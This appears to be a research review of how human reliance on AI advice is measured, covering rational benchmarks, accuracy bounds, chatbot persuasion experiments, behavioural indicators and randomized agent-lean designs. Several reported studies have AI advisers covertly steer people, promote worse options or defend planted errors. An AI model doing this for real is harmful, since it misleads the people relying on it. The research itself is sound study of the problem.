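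In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw an algorithm's advice immediately, while others answered first and then saw it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, the algorithm alone did slightly better on the cases given to the people who saw its advice immediately, so with similar accuracy, they fell slightly further short of what was possible. People who answered first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the advice.

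This last comparison is the least reliable of the three because the framework assumes researchers know what each person would have answered without advice, but people who saw the advice immediately did not give an initial answer to the question.

### What the amount of reliance implies about accuracy

A simpler calculation, which needs no rational decision-maker, also shows the difference between how much advice people follow and how well they choose which advice to follow. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people on Prolific to decide on 12 loan applications. The AI system's recommendation was right for eight of them (66.7%). Suppose a participant also follows eight recommendations. If those are the eight right ones, all 12 decisions are right. If the participant instead follows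 all four wrong recommendations and only four of the right ones, only four decisions are right. Joint accuracy can therefore range from 33.3% to 100% when the AI's accuracy and the participant's reliance are both 66.7%.

Reliance here means the share of all advice that people's final answers match, which is the agreement fraction, not the share of disagreement trials that Guo and colleagues use. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the general limits for questions with two options. If *a* is the agreement fraction and *q* is the AI system's accuracy, their result simplifies to:

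|*a* + *q* − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *q*|

The vertical bars mean that a negative number loses its minus sign. For an AI system that is right 66.7% of the time, the limits are:

| Share of advice followed | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy if followed at random | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0% | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 100% |
| 90% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 76.7% |
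| 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

(Jakubik and colleagues print 43.3% as the lowest accuracy at 90%. This must be a slip, because rejecting a tenth of the advice cannot cost more than ten points.)

The limits also show when people cannot outperform the AI system. If the system is right 90% of the time, anyone who rejects more than 20% of its advice will do worse than the system alone, however good their judgement. If it is right 70% of the time, the threshold rises to 60%.

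Accuracy alone shows little about reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is right 70% of the time and two kinds of explanation, each of which raises people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one kind, people follow 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With the other, they follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is all correct advice. In a study that reported only accuracy, the two explanations would appear equally good.

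Schoeffer and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance as following a larger share of the advice than the AI system gets right. They reason that perfect accuracy is possible only when the two shares are equal. In the invented experiment, people's answers matched 81% of the advice and the system was right 70% of the time. These people over-rely by this definition, although they under-rely by Guo and colleagues' definition.

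The rule works badly for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. By Schoeffer and colleagues' own figures, such people can expect to get 58% of the answers right if they follow 70% of the advice from a system that is right 70% of the time, and 70% if they follow all of it. Yet under the rule, the first level of reliance is appropriate and the second is over-reliance. A perfect score requires an agreement fraction equal to the system's accuracy, but that fraction isn't a sensible target for people who cannot expect a perfect score.

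### What the benchmark depends on

The rational benchmark avoids that problem, but it needs assumptions of its own. The first is about which information counts. In the invented experiment, the results change as follows if the rational decision-maker sees less or more:

| Information counted | Rational reliance level | Benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 100% | 0.70 | Undefined | Undefined |
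| The answers and the person's confidence | 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Everything, including which answer proved right | 62.5% | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

Without the confidence ratings, the best policy is to follow the AI system every time, because it is right on 250 of the 400 disagreement trials. The benchmark then equals the baseline, so the available gain is zero and the losses are undefined. A participant who used information the researchers had not recorded, such as a feeling of doubt, could score above the benchmark.

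Another piece of information could reverse this conclusion. Suppose some feature of the questions divides the disagreement trials into two halves, and the AI system is right on 190 of 200 trials in the first half and 60 of 200 in the second. The totals are the same as before, but the rational decision-maker would now follow the advice only in the first half. People followed it on 52.5% of all disagreement trials, so they would be slightly over-reliant. This standard is fair only if they could have noticed the feature and learned what it meant, which depends largely on the instructions and feedback.

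The example's second assumption is that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, whatever caused the mistake. Suppose instead that a doctor loses four points for abandoning a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice, perhaps because she would be liable for it. When her confidence is low, following the advice earns her one point 80% of the time and loses her four points 20% of the time, an average of zero. Keeping her own answer earns one point 20% of the time, an average of 0.2. She should therefore never follow the advice, and a reliance level of 52.5% would be far too high.

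Guo and colleagues recognise that researchers may assume payoffs that differ from those participants have in mind. A participant on fixed pay, for example, may reasonably care more about finishing quickly than about scoring slightly better. The form of the answer can also matter. In the experiment on defendants, people gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. People with the algorithm's advice gave better probabilities than people without it, but their yes-or-no predictions were not clearly better.

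Finally, the benchmark needs a lot of data. The available gain in the invented experiment comes entirely from the 150 high-confidence disagreement trials, where the person was right on 50 more trials than the AI system. Even if those trials were independent, the five-point gain would have a margin of error of over two points either way. Both losses are fractions of that gain, so they are uncertain too.

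The difficulty is greater when participants read long texts or detailed profiles, because almost every case is unique. Researchers then cannot count how often the AI system is right in cases of the same kind. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating two estimates:

- For the upper estimate, they treat the collected data as the whole truth. If a case is unique, the rational decision-maker in effect knows which answer was right, as in the bottom row of the table above.
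- For the lower estimate, they group similar cases together, work out the best choice for each group from part of the data, and check it on the rest. Grouping discards some information, so a real rational decision-maker could do at least as well.

The paper's main results for all three experiments use the upper estimate, which brings back the hindsight that the framework was meant to remove. This may also favour one of the paper's conclusions. In the invented experiment, moving from confidence to hindsight lowers reliance loss and raises discrimination loss, the same pattern that the paper reports for the LSAT questions. The paper repeats the analyses with the lower estimate and reaches the same conclusions, so the pattern is probably real, but its size is less certain.

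The framework also allows only a choice between the person's initial answer and the AI system's. It doesn't cover a participant who estimates 400, sees the AI system's estimate of 500 and settles on 450, or one who reconsiders and arrives at a third answer.

### Counting the errors that get through

Researchers who grade reliance by outcomes can reply that they are asking a different question. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer but misses it because of wrong advice from an AI system. The patient is no better off even if the advice was likely to be right given what the physician knew. A hospital that expects its doctors to catch the system's errors needs to know how often they miss them. It can measure this using only the doctors' initial answers, their final answers and the correct answers, without deciding what a rational doctor would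 have known.

The two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people should always follow an AI system that outperforms them on average if its errors are random and undetectable. They treat this case as easy and focus on systematic errors, which people may be able to recognise. Some earlier automation researchers had also defined appropriate reliance as whatever gives the best joint performance. The two sides still disagree about errors that someone might have detected but that a particular participant had no good reason to suspect, given the information they had.

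A researcher who shares Schemmer and colleagues' ethical concern about mistakes that AI advice causes can still use the rational benchmark by including that concern in the payoffs before calculating it, as in the example of the liable doctor.

None of the three views into which Raees and Papangelis sort the studies in their review uses a rational decision-maker as the standard, and they conclude that the field has yet to settle on its metrics. Reporting both kinds of result is possible whenever an experiment records initial answers and confidence. For the invented experiment, it would look like this:

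| | People | Rational decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 60 of 150 | 50 of 150 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 100 of 250 | 50 of 250 |

A hospital can see from the left-hand column that people followed 40% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer, which led to 60 errors. The right-hand column shows that they would have followed a third of that advice even with the best use of the available information, so better judgement of the same information could have prevented only ten of those errors. People lost 50 other answers, all by refusing corrections.

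## Conversations, agents and questions without a right answer

The usual scores for reliance need an initial answer, one piece of advice, a final answer and, in most cases, an answer key. A conversation with a chatbot may have none of these. Someone who wants career advice might arrive without a plan, read ten replies, use something from four of them and leave with a plan that nobody can mark as right or wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the judge-advisor procedure does not fit this kind of use, and they propose other measures.

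### What breaks in a conversation

A chatbot can influence people before it recommends anything. Suppose someone asks how to cut their heating bill, and the chatbot's first reply covers only boilers. If researchers then ask for an initial answer, the person names a boiler. When the chatbot goes on to recommend the same boiler, the researchers record no switch, though the person might have thought of insulation without the first reply. Jones and colleagues asked for the initial answer before the conversation started. This method measures the total change but doesn't identify which reply caused it.

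A reply can also be partly right. If a chatbot makes ten claims about a medicine and one is false, the reply is neither "right advice" nor "wrong advice". People may also accept the chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, and Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether that counts as reliance. Researchers can avoid the question by planting errors in particular claims and checking which of those claims appear in participants' final answers.

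Because people's own messages affect the replies, no two participants read the same text. Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot, but not to a particular conversation. They can therefore safely compare everyone who got one chatbot with everyone who got another, but comparing different conversations with the same chatbot is risky. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, longer conversations were slightly less persuasive. This may be because talking for longer helped people resist, or because people who were already resisting kept talking.

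Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measures that suit longer exchanges, but each has a weakness:

| Proposed measure | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into another) between a person's draft and final text | How much the text changed | People also revise without advice |
| Similarity in meaning, sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph | Which ideas people took, even if they reworded them | People may have had the same ideas already |
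| Influence of each turn of the conversation | When people moved towards the AI's view | People seldom state their current view, and asking for it may change it |
| Whether people achieve their goal | Whether the advice helped | Luck and other people also affect the result |

A no-advice arm deals with the first two weaknesses because it shows how much people without the AI system revise and how often they have the same ideas.

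The proposal to judge reliance by whether people reach their goal is harder to defend. Ibrahim and colleagues would count it as over-reliance when someone relies on the model and does not get the outcome they wanted. But a person may write an excellent job application with a chatbot's help and still lose to one of 200 other applicants. This is the umbrella problem again, since the standard depends on something the person could not have known. The definition also does not compare the outcome with what would have happened without the chatbot, although their definition of under-reliance includes a similar comparison. Random assignment can supply this comparison. If 30% of people with the chatbot find a job within three months and 25% of people without it do, the chatbot helped on average, and researchers do not have to classify each applicant's reliance.

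### Live chat or fixed replies

Researchers can let participants talk to a model live or show everyone replies prepared in advance. Live chat is closer to ordinary use, and the model can answer objections. But the model may also abandon the position it was told to defend, make unplanned errors or leave out an error it was told to include. Excluding the conversations in which this happens would make the randomly assigned groups less comparable, because the model probably gives way more often to participants who argue well. Researchers should keep those conversations in the main analysis and report how often the model failed to follow its instructions.

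Live experiments are also hard to repeat. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model that Jones and colleagues used, so other researchers can reread the published conversations but can't hold new ones with the same model. Stored replies remain available, and researchers can check every word before participants see them, but stored replies can't respond to a participant's question. This may not matter when people want a single fact. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with AI rarely declined to answer, whether the reply was live or stored. For a dispute about physics or a plan with many parts, losing the back-and-forth could remove much of the influence the researchers want to measure.

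*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant replied live, but the researchers limited how much its replies could vary. The 407 participants read about StormShield, a proposed flood barrier for an invented city, and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover its risks. They then questioned the assistant, which was based on GPT-5.4, and decided again. The assistant drew on the same prepared arguments against the experts for everyone, and each reply followed a template, with a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and an invitation to reconsider. The researchers also set the model's temperature, which controls how much its choice of words varies, to zero.

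This control let the researchers vary the presentation while keeping the arguments the same. Some people got a warm assistant that used praise and emojis, and some got explanations tailored to their job or hobbies. The assistant with neither feature lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

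Yazan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. Their design cannot show this, because participants always heard from the assistant last and could ask it questions, but got only a written assessment from the experts. The assistant also opposed the budget in every group, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have changed their minds just by taking a second look. Swapping the roles of the experts and the assistant for a random half of participants would test the claim directly.

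### A conversation against a hint or a human

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 participants to either a conversation of up to five minutes or a one-line hint. The conversations persuaded 42% of people to give up a confident, correct answer, and the hints persuaded 17%.

The researchers also wanted to know why a good track record makes an adviser more persuasive. People might come to trust it as a partner in conversation, or they might just learn that its answers are usually right. If they are only learning how good the answers are, a record should matter as much for a bare hint as for a conversation. These are the shares of people persuaded in the final trial:

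| | Right in the first four trials | Wrong in the first four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a good record raised the persuasion rate by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 points for a hint. The planned analysis compared odds instead. A good record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about eight in conversation and about five for a hint, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.57). The record also had a larger effect on the change in people's confidence in conversation than for a hint, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). Jones and colleagues consider the results consistent with people simply learning how good the answers are. Because the results depend so much on the choice of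 scale, the experiment doesn't settle whether a good record matters more in conversation.

It also can't show which part of a conversation persuades people. Those who chatted got reasons, a chance to object and more time on the question. Their instructions also described the chatbot only as "an advisor", while people in the hint group knew that their hints came from "an experimental AI assistant". A third group that read one fixed message with the full argument would help separate the effect of reasons from the effect of being able to reply.

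In the fourth experiment, the chatbot outdid human advisers, who were other participants, by 83% to 65%. Everyone who got advice also got feedback. Always being right, rather than being right half the time, helped the chatbot more than it helped the humans. Jones and colleagues infer that being correct is not enough to make people treat an adviser as a reliable guide.

Human advisers may have been less persuasive when arguing for correct answers because they gave worse reasons. In one conversation that the paper reproduces, a human argued for the right answer with mistaken reasoning but still persuaded the other person. The 18-point gap is a fair estimate of how a persuasive chatbot compares with an untrained person in a short text chat. It doesn't show that people would prefer the chatbot's advice to an expert's, or to the same words from a human.

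### Watching how people work

Some researchers look for over-reliance in what people do during the task, such as whether they check sources, ask follow-up questions or edit what they copy. If these process measures worked, software could warn people before they submitted a mistake. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting while they worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants did three kinds of task:

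- They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking, and over-reliance meant doing worse with it than without it.
- They summarised a scientific article of 700 words. The researchers told the chatbot to include 11 errors, and counted how many reached the summary.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 errors to work in, such as wrong admission prices, and the researchers again counted those that reached the final plan.

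Software cut each recording into short stretches of between 10 and 60 seconds and grouped similar stretches together. Liu and colleagues found five patterns that were linked to over-reliance:

| Task | More over-reliant people | Less over-reliant people |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six passages a minute without editing them | Pasted one to three, and often edited around them |
| Article and trip | – | Read the task page carefully at the start |
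| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its reply, then ranked the items alone |
| Article | Scrolled roughly and pasted long passages at the end | Clicked on particular places and edited them |
| Ranking | Paused for a long time, asked the chatbot, then accepted its answer | – |

These patterns are plausible, but they are only loosely related to over-reliance. The software produced 154 groups of similar behaviour. Liu and colleagues kept the 54 whose average over-reliance was similar in the data used to find the groups and in a separate test set. Only 18 of those, about one in eight of the original groups, had clearly high or low over-reliance. The patterns also varied with the task.

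Even those 18 groups may be less informative than they look. The researchers used the test set to choose which groups to keep, so some may have passed by luck. The stretches also overlap heavily. A new one started every second, so neighbouring 60-second stretches share 59 seconds, and a 15-minute task yields more than 800 stretches. But each person had only one over-reliance score per task, so the evidence still comes from 77 people. A stricter test would use the behaviour of new participants to predict how many planted errors they will keep.

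The link between pasting and over-reliance is partly automatic, because someone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error and doesn't edit it has kept the error. But if a chatbot makes no mistakes, someone who pastes everything and someone who checks every line hand in equally accurate work.

Live chat creates another problem for counting errors in the final trip plan. The chatbot gave its false information about Copenhagen when people asked about the relevant topics, so people could see different numbers of errors. The researchers divided the errors in each plan by the number they had planted, not by the number each person saw. Suppose one person asks about two museums, sees two errors and keeps both, while another asks about ten places, sees ten errors and keeps four. The first person gets the lower over-reliance score (2 out of 20, against 4 out of 20), despite accepting every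 error they saw while the second caught most of theirs. Researchers should search each conversation for the planted errors and divide by the number that appeared.

Follow-up questions are no clearer a sign of care. Some of the more over-reliant people hesitated and questioned the chatbot, but the researchers had told it to defend its errors convincingly. A question can help only if the reply contains something that exposes the mistake. Checking an outside source is a more promising sign. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on a model and rarely check it may be over-relying even when their answers are right. That seems reasonable for a doctor's decisions but not for a film recommendation, where checking would be more trouble than most mistakes.

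Process measures can show how the work went wrong, which final answers cannot. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine the agent's work. Participants chose how much to delegate, so people who knew less may have both delegated more and missed more errors.

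### Randomising what the AI favours

Many decisions people make with an agent have no right answer. An analyst may have to choose between two respectable statistical methods, for example, and calling either one wrong would only reflect the researcher's preference. Researchers can still measure the AI system's influence by randomly assigning which option it favours for each participant, then counting how often people choose that option.

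The random choice makes the comparison fair even when one option is much more popular. Suppose 80 of 100 analysts prefer one method, 20 prefer the other, and all of them ignore the agent. The agent favours each method about half the time, so about 40 of the 80 and ten of the 20 will match it by coincidence. The total would be about 50 however popular each method was. If people match the agent much more than half the time, it must have influenced them. The researcher doesn't need an answer key or people's initial answers.

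*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) used this design at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German-language news report, each person spent about an hour on an analysis with Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to assess whether an advisory service had made the farms in an invented cooperative more productive, then recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it.

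Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces a list of the five decisions this involved:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much productivity changed over time |
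| Which farms the estimate should cover | All members of the cooperative | Only those that used the service |
| How to weight the farms | Equally | By how much they produce |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, not to misrepresent the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had been told to favour one option.

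On the first four decisions, people chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. This figure overstates the agent's influence, because half of the choices would have matched by chance if people had ignored the agent. If people choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the other, the agent's influence is the difference, 72 percentage points, which is the effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report. If nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, about 72% of these choices would have been different had the coin toss made the agent favour the other option.

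Participants who had already taken a side on a decision were 53 percentage points more likely to switch sides if the agent leaned the other way than if it agreed with them. This comparison resembles a switch fraction with a control group, since the participants whose agent agreed with them show how often people switched anyway. It is fair as long as the agent's lean did not affect who took a side.

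The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 people making one recommendation each, the estimate is very imprecise. But the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, probably because each earlier choice changed the estimated benefit of the service. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, mentions that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. A modest change in the estimate could therefore turn a recommendation to extend the service into one to end it.

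That prediction was exploratory, and a repeat of the study might well find a lower figure. If it holds up, though, it points to a serious problem with experiments that ask for a decision just before and just after final advice. Such an experiment would have found a weak effect on the recommendation and missed the earlier influence through the choice of methods.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters less than it would for a marginal result, because an effect of 72 points hardly depends on details of the analysis. The finding may not extend to other agents or data, because it comes from one agent and one dataset.

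### Persuaded, indifferent or misled

Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants could afterwards recall most of what they had decided, and that over half considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

KIberblick's headline goes too far in taking this to mean that experts followed the agent without noticing. Participants had to justify their choices, and a good reason for weighting farms equally is a fact about farms, not about who suggested it. A scientist convinced by a colleague will usually repeat the argument without naming the colleague. Failing to mention an influence is weaker evidence of unawareness than denying it when asked. The Transmitter describes an older experiment that found such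 denials. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices, which influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on their professional judgement. Turner reads the Anthropic study more cautiously than KIberblick, and seems right that people's own reports of how much they relied on AI are incomplete.

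The study also can't show whether people were persuaded or just didn't mind which method they used, as Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst who thinks two methods are about equally good may accept the agent's suggestion to save time, then repeat its argument because the form asks for one. Another may have held a firm view and changed it after thinking hard about what the agent wrote. Both follow the agent's lean and may explain their choice in the same words.

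An experiment could separate persuasion from indifference by having the agent state its preference without reasons for a random half of the participants. If that half followed the agent as often as the other half did, its arguments would have mattered little. Researchers could also give everyone a similar set of data some weeks later, without the agent. People who had been persuaded should tend to choose the same methods again, but indifferent participants should have no particular reason to.

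Following the agent's lean was not a mistake either, because both options were defensible. Deferring to the agent may even have been sensible. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The researchers did not randomise who had the agent, so it may not account for the whole difference, but participants who found it competent at coding had some reason to trust its choice of methods. Outside the experiment, the larger risk is that the leans would not be random. Random leans roughly cancel out across 50 coin flips, but a popular model that always prefers the same method could push thousands of analyses in one direction, and their agreement would look like independent support.

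One of the study's planned tests comes close to identifying mistakes. The board had set a threshold, so a recommendation could contradict the analyst's own estimate, which would be an error whichever methods the analyst chose. The agent's lean raised the rate of such contradictions by an estimated 23 points, but chance could explain this (p = 0.110). Checks for internal consistency are worth including in any study without an answer key, with enough participants to detect a difference.

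Researchers can also test whether influence does harm by designing options of unequal quality. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues with 233 participants. People rated four ways of handling a situation, such as choosing a fitness tracker or making up with a friend, before and after they talked to an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option to be the best and gave some advisers a hidden instruction to promote a worse one. Those advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of people still called them helpful.

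This design can show harm only if one accepts the researchers' view of which choice is best. That view is easy to accept when the inferior option is a fictional fitness tracker, but it is harder to be certain that someone who avoids a friend after a fight has chosen badly.

Researchers can avoid imposing their own view by using each participant's values as the standard. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), every participant met three advisers built from a profile of that person's values, and saw their responses to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision the person's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants chose which adviser they would rather ask, and later which they would allow to write a message or act for them. These choices show whom people would rely on, but not how much the advice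 would change their decisions. Measuring that would require recording a decision before and after the advice. Even then, someone who went against their profile might have been misled, or might have learned something about what they wanted.
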